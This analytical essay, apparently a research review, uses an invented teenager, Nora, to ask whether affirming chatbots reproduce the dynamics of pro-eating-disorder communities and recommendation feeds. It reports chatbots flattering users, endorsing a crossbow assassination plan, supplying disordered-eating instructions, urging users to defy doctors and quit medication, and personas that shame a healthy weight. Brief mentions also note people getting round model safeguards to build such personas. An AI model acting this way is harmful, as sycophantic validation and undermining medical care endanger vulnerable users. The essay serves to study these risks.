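Co-rumination takes only two people, so friends can make each other worse without a shared ideology or a larger group. Pairs also form within pro-eating-disorder communities, and they resemble Nora's chats more than a forum with thousands of members does. These pairs help distinguish harms that need a group from those that need only one attentive listener.

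It also matters whether the chatbot is a general assistant such as ChatGPT, a companion such as Replika, or a persona that a user has written to promote eating disorders.

### Friends, buddies and coaches

The psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the idea of co-rumination in a 2002 study of schoolchildren. Children who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. In a 2007 study, Rose and two colleagues surveyed 813 pupils twice, six months apart. Among girls, co-rumination predicted both worse symptoms and closer friendships, and these in turn predicted more co-rumination. Among boys, it predicted only closer friendships.

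Nora could therefore be right that her nightly chats comfort her and still be worse off because of them. A chatbot may make the habit easier to keep up because, unlike a friend, it has no troubles of its own and doesn't need to sleep. But the friends in Rose's studies confided in each other, which a user and a chatbot don't do, and questionnaires can't prove that the talking caused the symptoms. Her studies are a reason to look for the same pattern in chatbot users, but they don't show that it exists there.

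In pro-anorexia ("pro-ana") communities, many people look for a "buddy". Simons, Noteboom and van Furth (2023), in *Pro-anorexia coaches prey on individuals with eating disorders*, define a buddy as someone who wants to lose weight together with another person, with the two encouraging each other, sharing tips and competing. *How eating disorders are glorified on the Internet* warns that people with a distorted self-image confirm each other's distorted view until the illness seems normal to both. A chatbot can encourage a user and give her tips, but it has no body, so it can't be ill alongside her or compete with her to lose weight.

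A self-styled coach is a closer match, because he doesn't want to lose weight himself. Simons and colleagues posed as girls of 14 and 15 on a Dutch pro-ana website and analysed their chats with 31 coaches. They also surveyed 79 people who had met a coach online and interviewed 14 of them. Three-quarters of the 79 had been minors at first contact. Many of the coaches wanted sexual pictures or a meeting, and some used blackmail. *‘Anorexia coach’* (Sukunesan, 2021) describes coaches as typically middle-aged male sexual predators, but only just over half of the Dutch coaches said they were adult men, and 29% said they were minors.

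Some coaches won trust with a "personal" approach: they paid compliments, showed an interest and took the girl's wish to lose weight seriously. Others were "professional" and posed as experts. One young woman recalled the appeal of the personal approach: "Someone listens to you, takes you seriously, and wants to help you." Once the coaches had some trust, they set rules, which could include keeping the conversation private. Of the people surveyed, 77% had been given at least one rule.

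One person can therefore create dependence and secrecy without a group's support. The coaches did get some help from the community, though, because they found the girls on its websites, and most of the people surveyed had dealt with more than one coach. Simons and colleagues recruited for the survey through a blog post about coaches, and 133 of the 212 people who started it didn't finish, so the results don't show how common coaches are. The researchers also say nobody knows how contact with a coach affects the eating disorder itself.

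Much of a coach's power over a girl comes from fear, which a chatbot can't easily reproduce. It can't turn up at her house, and she can delete the app without a stranger threatening to publish her pictures. But a chatbot can respond attentively to what she tells it and sound like an expert, often in the same reply.

### Missing views and practical knowledge

The absence of other views carries over partly to general assistants and more fully to companion chatbots and pro-eating-disorder personas. No one else takes part in Nora's chat, so she hears another view only if she or the chatbot brings it up. A general assistant can usually explain what a doctor would say about restriction if Nora asks. A companion playing a devoted boyfriend is less likely to raise the matter, and a persona written to promote the illness may argue against the doctor's view.

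Chatbots can also supply practical knowledge. *Fake Friend* (2025), by CCDH, the campaigning group that tested AI tools in 2023, reports that ChatGPT produced instructions related to disordered eating, self-harm and substance abuse within minutes of simple interactions. CCDH chose the prompts, so its test shows what a determined user could get at the time but doesn't measure what most users receive. The newer models that Wang and colleagues tested were better at refusing to help people conceal symptoms than at withholding ordinary diet advice.

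The forum's members can tell Nora what they have tried, and she may trust them because they have suffered as she has. A chatbot has no such experience, but it can adapt general information to her circumstances, and she doesn't have to prove she is ill before it answers.

### Can one voice replace many?

People often take the agreement of many others as a sign that something is true or acceptable, which psychologists call social proof. Nora gets this from her forum when several strangers agree with her post. Her chatbot is a single source, and asking it again doesn't add another. She could ask chatbots from three companies, but developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods, so their agreement would be less independent than it looked.

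In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested how the size of a group affects conformity. He asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after actors in the room had given an obviously wrong answer. A single actor swayed hardly anyone. With two actors, people gave the wrong answer about 14% of the time, and with three, about 32%. But when one other person in the room gave the right answer, people made a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group.

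A lone chatbot might therefore do little to talk Nora out of something she could see for herself. But she already believes that eating less proves self-control, and the majority who disagree with her are her parents, her doctor and perhaps her friends. The chatbot acts as her ally against them, and in Asch's experiment one ally was enough to free people from most of the pressure to conform. The analogy is imperfect, because judging lines is not much like judging how to live, and Asch's ally was a person in the room. Still, it suggests that researchers who ask whether a chatbot can equal a crowd may be looking for more influence than it needs to do harm, since it may only need to stop Nora from feeling that everyone disagrees with her.

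The chatbot's apparent neutrality could make its agreement more persuasive than a forum member's. Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, though they didn't test whether one adviser who seems objective can outweigh several partisan ones. The number of voices hardly matters to users who believe that the AI is sentient or divine, as people did in the delusional spirals described in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*.

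*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) offers the fullest account of how one program could take the place of other people. Lucy Osler, a philosopher who co-wrote the paper on pro-ana sites with Krueger, starts from distributed cognition, the theory that people do some of their thinking with the help of things and people around them. In the standard example, a man with Alzheimer's disease called Otto uses a notebook as his memory. The more a person trusts, personalises and relies on a tool, the more fully it becomes part of their thinking. A chatbot with a memory feature scores high on all three.

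Osler thinks the important difference between a notebook and a chatbot is that the chatbot answers. People check their sense of reality against each other, as when Osler hears an annoying ringing and asks her partner whether he hears it too. A chatbot can seem to provide the same check because people experience it as a "quasi-Other", something they address as "you" even if they know it isn't conscious. It therefore combines the authority of a reference book with the reassurance of a companion. The Dutch coaches tended either to pose as experts or to act as friends, but a chatbot can do both.

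Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who in December 2021 entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told his Replika companion, Sarai, that he was an assassin. It replied that it was impressed, and later called his plan wise. Psychiatrists have long observed that people often don't act on their delusions. Osler suggests that Sarai may have helped Chail act on his by making a private fantasy feel shared. She calls this speculative. Chail was psychotic, depressed and hearing voices, and nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot.

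Osler accepts that cults and conspiracy groups can also share delusions, but says that people have to seek them out, while a chatbot is already on their phone and tends to agree with them. Longreads quotes her remark that she doesn't have a cult in her pocket, "but I do carry Claude." This is a good argument that more people will encounter an agreeable chatbot than a cult, but it doesn't show that the chatbot will persuade each of them as strongly as a cult would.

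### Borrowed feelings

Osler focuses mostly on beliefs about what is real. Mlonyeni's *Personal AI, deception, and the problem of emotional bubbles* deals with feelings and values, which are closer to Nora's problem. It discusses companions that learn to mirror a user's emotional language and attitudes instead of playing a fixed role. If Nora feels proud after skipping dinner, such a companion will come to sound proud of her. She believes the pride is the companion's own, but it is only reflecting hers. Mlonyeni calls the result an "emotional bubble", the false impression that something outside her has validated her feelings.

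Mlonyeni argues that Nora would stop encountering emotional attitudes that differ from her own, which is likely to stunt her emotional growth. Mlonyeni adds that if sharing a value requires sharing an emotion, as some philosophers hold, Nora would also believe that something outside her had validated her values, when only she had. The model of a perfect reasoner left this out because it dealt only with facts, not with whether restriction is admirable.

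"Bubble" is the right word because the argument is about missing attitudes and doesn't involve distrust. The argument is conceptual, and the part about values depends on a disputed theory of what values are. It also fits some chatbots better than others. If a coach persona scolds Nora for eating, that attitude comes from whoever wrote the persona rather than from her own feelings. She has then found real outside support for the illness, which the software only delivers.

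### Following a character she knows is invented

*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with novels and video games to explain how people can take encouragement from a program they know has no opinions. It builds on the work of the philosopher Kendall Walton, who argued that fiction works like children's make-believe. A reader can weep for a character who never existed, just as a child playing doctor can treat a cup as a stethoscope without being confused about what it is.

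On this view, a chatbot's text is the cup. Unlike a novel, a chatbot responds, so the user and the software make up the story together. A woman named Ayrin set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo and gave him a personality. The chatbot then added details, including that Leo had two other lovers. Ayrin said she didn't believe Leo was real, but that "the effects that he has on my life are real."

Voinea and colleagues call this kind of fiction "leaky". A novel ends, but a companion is always available, remembers what its user said and appears in a window that looks just like a chat with a friend. The user also brings real facts into the story. If Nora tells a companion about dinner with her parents, that dinner really happened, and a plan she and the companion make for tomorrow will affect what she eats for breakfast.

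This explains why reminding people that a chatbot isn't a person may do so little, without assuming they are foolish. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with labels is consistent with this, since a reply affected people about as strongly when they thought an AI had written it as when they thought a person had. But this explanation fits companions and personas much better than general assistants. When Nora asks an assistant whether restriction is dangerous, she wants to know and isn't pretending anything. She'll probably take the answer as information.

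The theory also doesn't explain why most people can enjoy a dark story without acting it out. Voinea and colleagues think most users will probably keep the fiction separate from real life. This may be harder for someone with an eating disorder, because the story is about something she is already doing.

### Does a chatbot create distrust, or only leave people out?

Distrust of outsiders separates an echo chamber from a bubble, and the evidence that chatbots encourage it is mixed. A chatbot can fail to mention Nora's mother, take Nora's side against her, or tell Nora not to trust her. Only the last resembles the echo chamber Nguyen describes, and researchers have documented it less often than the other two.

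By contrast, the two chatbots that Sheen and colleagues tested encouraged secretive, underweight adolescents to talk to their parents. Replika, however, took the user's side when it told a simulated user that other people often misunderstand discipline. The clearest case of a chatbot opposing a doctor comes from the Consumer Federation of America (2026), which tested therapy characters. Two of them eventually supported the user in coming off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision. One encouraged the user to disagree with their doctor and follow the chatbot's advice instead. The safeguards weakened as the conversations went on, so a short test could have missed this. The organisation campaigns for regulation, and its finding shows only that such replies can occur.

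A chatbot can also side against Nora's mother even if it has no general tendency to discredit people, because its only information about her comes from Nora. Osler gives the example of asking Claude how to recover a large inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts the story and suggests next steps. Leuenberger makes the similar point in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that a companion can't watch what its user does or ask anyone else about it. If Nora writes that her mother is controlling, the chatbot may offer advice on living with a controlling mother, so that Nora's own complaint sounds to her like an outside assessment.

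Osler doubts that better fact-checking will solve this, because no database records whether Nora's mother is controlling. Forums have the same problem, since their members also have only Nora's word for it, and they bring in their own quarrels with their mothers. An aunt or a family doctor who had met both Nora and her mother would be better placed to judge than a chatbot or a forum.

An echo chamber needs a general reason to discount what outsiders say, so a grudge against one person isn't enough. Researchers have little evidence that chatbots create such a reason from nothing. But someone who also uses a pro-eating-disorder forum may have already learned there that outsiders can't understand her. A chatbot that never questions this belief leaves it in place, and each complaint it agrees with seems to give her more evidence for it.

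### Belonging, rivalry and rising standards

Osler and Krueger ask why people stay on pro-ana sites after learning everything practical the sites can teach. Their answer draws on the philosopher María Lugones, who wrote about the "ease" people feel in some social worlds and not in others. People feel at ease where they speak the local language, agree with the norms, have friends and share a history. A pro-ana site can offer all of this to someone who feels watched and misunderstood at home.

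A companion chatbot can imitate much of this by picking up Nora's vocabulary, agreeing with her values and referring to last week's conversation. But forum members build a shared history largely by confiding in each other, and a companion can only invent something to confide. One member whom Osler and Krueger quote first visited pro-ana sites for tips, but later went mainly to get and give support. A companion doesn't need support, so Nora can't help it except in make-believe, and it can't give her the sense of being useful to someone.

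A chatbot doesn't give its user a group to belong to. No one expels her for eating, and an ordinary assistant will help her just as readily if she decides to recover. On a pro-eating-disorder forum, support may depend on following the group's unhealthy norms, as Feldhege and colleagues note. Shared identity therefore doesn't carry over to general assistants, and only partly carries over to companion chatbots. Leaving a chatbot should also be easier than leaving a community, although people who grow attached to a companion can still grieve for it.

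Competition carries over least. Some of the young women in the Dutch study were competing to lose weight fastest, which made them readier to take risks and listen to a coach. Nora can't beat a chatbot at losing weight or envy its body, but a persona can still judge her and give her a standard to meet. Futurism found personas on Character.AI that chastised users for being a healthy weight, even when the reporters had set the account's age to 16.

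Rising norms are harder to assess. Members of the Reddit community that Feldhege and colleagues followed set more extreme goals over time, perhaps because they could see each other's. A chatbot has no goals for Nora to see, but it might still push hers upwards. Imagine a scale from 0 to 10 for how strict she thinks she ought to be. She starts at 4, and each week she moves a quarter of the way towards what she hears:

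| What Nora hears | After 1 week | After 2 weeks | After 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forum whose members average 8 | 5 | 5.75 | 7.96 |
| A chatbot that returns exactly her own view | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A chatbot that always goes one point further than she does | 4.25 | 4.5 | 8 |

The forum changes her quickly at first, then more slowly as she approaches its average. A chatbot that perfectly mirrors her doesn't change her at all. A chatbot that always goes a little further than she does changes her slowly, but it has no average to stop at, and after 16 weeks it has changed her more than the forum has. The numbers are invented, and a real forum's average can rise, but the example shows that researchers would need to measure whether replies merely match what a user has said or go beyond it. The studies of Replika and of delusional conversations found chatbots doing both, but they didn't track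 anyone's eating goals over several months.

### Where are the critics?

On Twitter, a large group of users openly attacked the pro-anorexia clusters, and members of those clusters might have seen the attacks. Nobody can come across Nora's private chat by chance and object to it. Voinea and colleagues point out that companies can monitor conversations and step in, which makes the company the only outsider able to notice a problem.

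A general assistant may also object to Nora's plan without being asked, and she can ask it for the case against the plan whenever she likes. Many pro-ana sites allow less criticism than this because they expel people who argue. But Nora can end the chatbot's criticism by closing the chat, rephrasing the question or telling the chatbot to be more supportive.

If Nguyen is right that attacks can strengthen an echo chamber, the absence of critics in a private chat has some benefit for Nora, because she has no hostile strangers to defy. But she also can't happen to meet someone there who used to think as she does and has changed her mind, which might do her more good than an argument.

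### Can a chatbot stand in for the network?

The 3N model combines a need to matter, a narrative and a network. A chatbot can partly meet the need. Leuenberger describes conversations with companion chatbots as focused entirely on the user's life and interests, which can be a relief to someone who feels ignored. A chatbot can also support the narrative by restating Nora's idea that hunger is discipline or, if it has a coach persona, by giving her that idea in the first place.

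The network is a harder case because it has several effects. It validates the narrative, introduces Nora to people who share it, draws her away from people who don't, and gives her standing among its members. A chatbot can also validate the narrative and draw her away from those people, if only by taking up her evenings. But it can't introduce her to anyone, and its praise gives her no standing because it would praise the next user just as warmly.

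How much this matters depends on whether people need only to feel respected or need respect from someone who could have withheld it. *Radicalized by Thinness* (2023) defines the need as a wish to feel that one matters or merits respect. If the feeling is enough, a companion chatbot's make-believe respect might satisfy it. Otherwise, an endlessly agreeable chatbot will satisfy people for a while and then seem hollow, and a coach persona that is hard to please may come closer to the real thing. The model's supporters have tested it on people who feel isolated and support political violence, but those tests don't settle what happens when the network is a chatbot rather than a group of people.

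A chatbot is therefore at best a partial substitute for a harmful community. It seems better suited to keeping someone in a belief than to recruiting her, because most of the features it lacks are the ones that draw a newcomer into a group and give her a place there. The exception is a chatbot persona written with the group's narrative built in.

### When the pair becomes a group

*Character Flaws*, a report by the network analysis company Graphika, found that existing networks of pro-eating-disorder and self-harm accounts are among the communities behind harmful character chatbots. Some of the people involved know how to get round the safeguards on leading companies' models. Others use template websites, which let people without technical skill make a persona within minutes, according to CyberScoop. It also reports that communities making these characters hold events to find the best ones.

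A character made by a community brings back most of what the one-to-one conversation lacked. The makers have an audience, a shared project and a way to earn status. They can also pass on the group's norms to people who never join it. Nora might reject a forum full of strangers and still spend an evening talking to a character that its members wrote, tested and recommended to each other.

Sharing personas isn't harmful in itself. Graphika notes that a Teen Vogue article on its findings also looked at how people use chatbots in recovery from eating disorders. A recovery group could write and test a character just as a pro-ana group can. But users can't rely on a persona's recovery label, because some personas on Character.AI falsely posed as recovery guides.

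Groups also form around ordinary companion chatbots. *My Boyfriend Is AI*, a 2025 study by researchers at MIT, analysed about 1,500 popular posts from a Reddit community of more than 27,000 people interested in AI partners. Members described comfort and relief from loneliness, but also dependence, and grief when an update changed their companion. Leuenberger writes that people with AI companions often face shame and stigma. A forum gives them company, and mockery from outsiders could give them a reason to stop listening to outsiders. An echo chamber could then form among the forum's human members, with chatbots as their shared interest.

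Such groups can also help people leave. Many of the users whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied belonged to a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Members' beliefs about their chatbots probably matter more than the fact that they meet to discuss them.

The verdicts in the table are for one person using each kind of chatbot alone. If users share personas or meet in forums, the community column may also apply to them.

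| Condition | Pro-eating-disorder community | General assistant | Companion | Persona that promotes the illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other views are absent | Largely holds | In part: it can supply them | Largely holds | Holds |
| Distrust of outsiders | Holds on many sites | In part: a few serious cases | In part: it may echo complaints | In part: some discourage seeking help |
| Agreement from many people | Holds | Fails, but seeming neutrality may partly make up for it | Fails, but an ally may be enough | Fails, unless a group recommends it |
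| Shared identity | Holds | Fails | In part | In part |
| Competition and status | Holds | Fails | Fails | In part: it judges, but offers no rivals |
| Practical knowledge | Holds | In part: varies by model and request | In part | Holds for some |
| Rising norms | Holds in one Reddit community | Untested | Untested | Untested, but starts out extreme |
| Critics are present | Nearby, but members may expel or dismiss them | In part: the chatbot can object | Seldom | Fails |

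## How does an affirming chatbot differ from a recommendation feed?

Unlike Nora's forum, her video app and chatbot respond to her alone, adapt to what she does and don't give her a group to join. She can use the app just by watching, but she has to write to the chatbot.

### Five steps in each system

Suppose Nora believes that eating less proves self-control, and she uses an affirming chatbot and a recommendation feed on the same evening. The example is invented, but most of the responses she gets resemble ones researchers have found in feeds or companion chatbots.

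In the video app:

| Step | What the software learns | What it shows | What Nora does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She watched a clip about discipline and thinness twice | A similar clip by someone else | Watches to the end |
| 2 | She finished the clip | A dieting clip that similar viewers finished | Finds it upsetting but can't look away |
| 3 | She finished that one too | Another dieting clip | Presses "not interested" |
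| 4 | She rejected one clip | A workout video | Swipes it away |
| 5 | She skipped exercise | A recovery video that similar viewers watched | Watches half, then closes the app |

In the chat:

| Step | What the chatbot learns | What it writes | What Nora does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She thinks eating less proves self-control | Praise for her discipline | Says she felt ashamed after dinner |
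| 2 | How she feels, and why | Sympathy that treats dinner as a lapse | Says she will restrict tomorrow |
| 3 | Her plan | Support for the plan | Says her mother would object |
| 4 | Her side of a family disagreement | A suggestion that her mother doesn't understand her | Asks whether the plan is dangerous |
| 5 | She has a doubt | A warning, or reassurance that fits its earlier replies | Reconsiders, or feels surer |

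After five steps, the app has recorded what held Nora's attention, but not why. She has told the chatbot her belief, her plan and her doubt in her own words. Her messages still may not show that she is ill, because she hasn't said so.

### Choosing posts and writing replies

According to *Recommended Selves* (2026), a feed chooses what to show users based largely on what similar users have already engaged with. It can therefore show Nora a subject she has never looked for because strangers with similar viewing habits engaged with it. A chatbot starts from her own message, so it is less likely to introduce a belief and more likely to develop one she already has. *When the Loop Closes* (2026) similarly argues that a feed selects information, while a language model reflects and elaborates the user's existing way of thinking.

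In this respect, a chat is more like a search engine. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* notes that a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends, whereas the search term tightly constrains search results. Nora's words also constrain a chatbot's replies, which gives her more control, but she may not use it to widen her view. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which conversations with search tools built on language models led to selective exposure and more polarised opinions, even when the model was meant to be neutral.

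A feed can also show Nora only what someone has already posted. No creator has made a video about her dinner or her argument with her mother, so even a well-matched clip will fit her life loosely. A chatbot can write about both within seconds. It still depends indirectly on other people's writing, because developers trained it on their text. Psychiatric Times notes that this text includes Reddit posts and diet industry advertising as well as scientific articles. If a moderator deletes a harmful video, the feed can no longer show it, but deleting a web page doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

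The chatbot can also change its position while Nora is talking to it, whereas a feed can choose a different clip but can't change the clip itself. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) measured how chatbots' positions changed in conversation, using 266 participants and 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some participants read a fixed statement, some debated a standard chatbot, and others debated a chatbot that had personal details about them.

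Participants' opinions barely changed, but the chatbots' stances moved substantially towards the participants', and moved further when the chatbots had the personal details. Messages in which participants told a personal story were the most likely to change either side's stance. Nora's account of her dinner is such a story, so a chatbot that began by questioning her belief might challenge it more gently as she described her evening. The experiment doesn't show that this would make her more certain, and the participants' steady opinions are a reason to doubt that one conversation would change her belief much.

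### Does putting a belief into words strengthen it?

By the third step of the chat, Nora has stated a belief and announced a plan, while in the app she has not had to write a sentence. *Understanding Self-Effects in Social Media* (2017) uses the term "self-effects" for the effects of a message on the person who sends it. Researchers have found that sending a message can affect the sender's opinions, though the effects are often small.

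*Introducing the Opinion-Overconfidence Effect* reports three studies in which people became more confident about a topic after giving their opinion on it. Writing the opinion produced the increase, and posting it publicly did not seem to matter. If this is right, Nora could become surer of her belief by typing it into a private chat, even before the chatbot replies.

Other studies suggest that an audience does matter. *How social are self-effects?* (Winter, Vos and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2008 experiment in which people who presented themselves as outgoing on a public blog later saw themselves as more outgoing, while people who did so in a private document did not. Lew and Flanagin (2024) also found that public commitment mattered when people shared memories on social media. These studies dealt with personality and memory, which may explain why they disagree with the research on opinions.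 A chat is somewhere between a diary and a blog, because nobody Nora knows will read it but the chatbot answers her. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether those answers have the effect of an audience.

Winter and colleagues tested how replies to a post affect its writer's opinion. They asked 161 students in Amsterdam to write a post for or against a proposed ban on shared bicycles. Each student then received an approving comment, a disagreeing comment or no comment. On average, students' opinions moved 0.21 points on a seven-point scale toward the side they had argued. Among students whose opinions weren't already at one end of the scale, the shift was 0.29 points after approval, 0.31 after no comment and 0.02 after disagreement.

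Approval therefore added nothing to the effect of writing, and it didn't make students more certain. Disagreement may have cancelled the effect, though the difference was small and appeared only after the researchers excluded students with extreme opinions. Because everyone wrote a post, the experiment can't show how opinions would have changed without writing. One comment about bicycles is also very different from months of praise for something that shapes how a person sees herself. Still, the result suggests a chatbot might help Nora just by not agreeing, even if it doesn't persuade her.

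Evidence from people with stronger beliefs is less worrying. In *Just the Facts*, some participants rated their belief in a conspiracy theory before writing out their evidence for it, and others rated it afterwards. The first group averaged 82.5 out of 100 and the second 80.5, which is not a significant difference. But both groups had already described the theory in writing before they rated it, and people who start above 80 have little room to become surer.

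People also adapt what they say to their listener. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* describes the classic experiment, in which participants tell a listener about a person they know the listener likes or dislikes. They slant the description to suit the listener, and later remember the person with the same slant. Unlike a feed, a chatbot gives Nora a listener to adapt to. If she learns that it responds warmly to talk of discipline, she may start to describe her meals in those terms and then remember them that way, though nobody has shown this effect with a chatbot.

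The strongest evidence that words can change beliefs comes from asking people to argue against their own views. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 39 laboratories asked 4,898 people to write either an essay against their own view or a neutral one. The two groups had different attitudes afterward. The traditional explanation is that people change their minds to avoid feeling inconsistent, so the effect should be larger when they freely choose to write the essay. The effect was no larger in that case, so its cause is uncertain.

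The Body Project, an eating-disorder prevention programme, uses this method. Young women who are unhappy with their bodies meet in groups and criticise the thin ideal, for example by writing a letter about the harms of pursuing it. *Evaluating whether a peer-led dissonance-based eating disorder prevention program prevents onset* (D'Adamo, Ghaderi and colleagues, 2023) combined three randomised trials of 1,092 women at high risk, followed for two to four years. Compared with women who did expressive writing, those in the programme had about a third of the odds of developing purging disorder and about half the odds of developing bulimia, according to *Recent Innovations in Eating Disorder Prevention and Early Intervention*. The trials found no clear effect on anorexia or binge eating disorder.

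The women who did expressive writing also put their thoughts into words, so what someone argues for seems to matter more than the act of writing. Nora argues for restriction every night, which by the same reasoning could entrench her belief. But this is inferred from a programme in which women, most of whom weren't ill yet, argued the opposite in a group.

Small actions in a feed probably commit her to much less. The University of Florida's *Just Think About It* describes an experiment in which liking or sharing a brand's Facebook post changed people's attitudes to the brand only slightly, and no more than imagining doing so.

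### Many authors or one adviser

In the video app, Nora sees many creators and can judge them separately. She may notice that one sells diet plans. In the chat, every reply seems to come from the same adviser, so her trust in one answer can carry over to the next.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge such an adviser over five conversations about science, logic and probability. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a chatbot with a record of good advice 67% of the time and one with a record of bad advice 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they couldn't tell the two apart. The chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

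Nobody will tell Nora the right answer to whether eating less is admirable, so she is in the second situation. In another of the experiments, participants followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% to 65%). The human advisers were other participants, not doctors or friends. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, though the researchers didn't assign it at random.

Jones and colleagues also found that a conversation persuaded people much more than a one-line hint from the same AI. The hint only named an answer and gave no reasons, so this is weak evidence that chat is more persuasive than a post. *Just the Facts* offers a fairer comparison. A full dialogue lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 14.6 points, a single message written for that participant lowered it by 11.8, and a chat about something else lowered it by 1.4. The back-and-forth may have added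 only a little. A feed can't write a message for Nora, though it could happen to show her a video that answers her reasons well.

Hearing many voices doesn't automatically protect her either. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 chatbot conversations with earlier deliberative polls, in which groups of people discuss policy. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed after the group discussions but not after the chatbot conversations. The groups included people who disagreed and could answer each other. A feed full of dieting videos has many authors, but they may not disagree or have a chance to answer each other.

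### Questioning the belief

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can answer what Nora has said. If the app's software detected a problem, it could show her baking videos instead of dieting videos, or add a general warning, but it couldn't ask her why eating less proves anything.

Under the grading guide Wang and colleagues used in their test of eating-disorder replies, a reply to a request about idealised bodies is medium risk if it leaves out the harmful material but treats the request as normal. To be low risk, it must also name the harmful comparison and gently interrupt it. Swapping one video for another in Nora's feed leaves out the harmful material but doesn't show her what was wrong with it.

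Even early chatbots could sometimes do this. In the tests by Sheen and colleagues, Claude addressed the reason for a diet as well as the diet itself, advising an invented adolescent not to judge their body or start a diet because of someone else's hurtful comment. A chatbot could go further and invite Nora to argue against the thin ideal herself, as the Body Project asks its participants to do. It is an open question whether the exercise works without a group, and she would have to be willing to try it.

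Correction in a chat has limits too. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations did not give people a lasting ability to judge new claims. A good conversation might give Nora little protection from a new video the next day. Research with patients is also at an early stage. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* describes a pilot in which 26 adults with eating disorders tried a chatbot called WellnessBot. Their symptoms eased over time, but the pilot had no comparison group, so they might have improved anyway.

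### Has anyone compared the two directly?

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to an affirming chatbot or a recommendation feed and compared the effects, on eating disorders or anything else. The closest comparison is a piece of data journalism about politics, Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026). Burn-Murdoch had earlier used survey data to show that the radical right and left are over-represented among people who post on social media. The article used the same data, which Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies as the Cooperative Election Study, to examine popular chatbots, and found that all of them nudge people away from extreme positions.

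UnHerd (2026) calls the analysis "at best, questionable". A basic problem is that the analysis compares the opinions of people who post with the tendency of chatbots' answers, and doesn't follow anyone who uses both. Language Log mentions reports of "AI psychosis" as contrary evidence. Both findings can be true, because a chatbot might give most people moderate answers about tax and still endorse one person's private belief for months.

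*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes the echo chambers of recommendation feeds as the closest analogy to the effect it predicts for chatbots. It uses "echo chamber" loosely, to mean repeated exposure to one agreeable view. But it adds that reviews of the evidence on feeds haven't reached a definite conclusion.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a harmless belief, such as that early risers get more done, and give everyone the same supporting arguments. One group would watch strangers make them in a feed, another would read them in one message, and a third would meet them in a chat after stating the belief. Until someone does this, most of the comparison rests on separate studies:

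| Difference | Feed | Chatbot | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Selects existing posts | Writes new text | Known from the design; effect on users inferred |
| What it learns from | Behaviour | The user's own words | Known from the design; effect on users inferred |
| Adjustment | Between posts | Within a conversation | Measured for chatbots on controversial topics |
| Supply | What other people have posted | Written on demand | Known from the design; effect on users inferred |
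| The user's part | Mostly watching | Stating the belief | Self-effects measured, with mixed results; chat against feed inferred |
| Voices | Many visible authors | One apparent adviser | Trust in AI advisers measured on reasoning questions; contrast with feeds inferred |
| Response to a harmful belief | Shows something else | Can question it | Measured for conspiracy theories; inferred for eating disorders |

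### The same mistake about what users want

Companies can tune both systems to keep people coming back. In a June 2026 opinion article, *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel argue that this matters more than the difference between a conversation and a feed. They point out that the encouraging studies, in which chatbots weaken conspiracy beliefs, used chatbots that researchers had designed to challenge people. A company that needs people's attention has reasons to build chatbots that affirm them instead.

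OpenAI began showing advertisements to ChatGPT's free users in early 2026, and within six weeks they were earning money at a rate of more than $100 million a year. The company says that advertisements don't influence the answers. Brady and Finkel reply that the danger is many small design decisions that favour longer use, rather than advertisers changing particular answers. Their prediction is plausible and based on the history of social media, but they offer no evidence that advertising has made ChatGPT more sycophantic.

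*Technological folie à deux* calls the underlying problem "proxy failure", in which a system learns to maximise a substitute for what people need, such as a thumbs-up. Watch time has the same weakness. In NEDA's *Social Media Community Report* (2026), people who thought social media had triggered eating-disorder thoughts or behaviour spent about as much time online as people who didn't, but they were twice as likely to find body-focused posts hard to avoid even when they tried. The survey relies on people's own accounts of what triggered them, so it can't establish the cause, but it does show that time spent can be a poor measure of what someone wants.

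A feed that relies on watch time can count Nora's distress as interest, while a chatbot that relies on thumbs-up ratings can count her relief at being praised as help. She would recognise the first mistake more easily because the dieting clip felt bad while she was watching it.

Both systems may also change the choices they learn from. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The conversations changed whom people preferred to turn to, even among those who had not chosen AI support. If a month of chats changes whom Nora wants to confide in, her wish to keep using the chatbot is weak evidence that it was good for her to start.

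### What outsiders can check

Researchers can study a feed without the company's help, because the posts in it are usually public. They can also ask users to donate their viewing histories, as the Melbourne team did, or open test accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes test accounts operated by language models. The model can like a post, follow its author, open the replies or ignore the post, and is instructed to do one of the first three at least once every five posts.

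This makes it easy to test many invented users. But the four actions don't include lingering on a post, which Nora's app used to choose what to show her. The model also handles each post without any record of what it did before, so the invented users can't become fascinated with a subject or tired of it.

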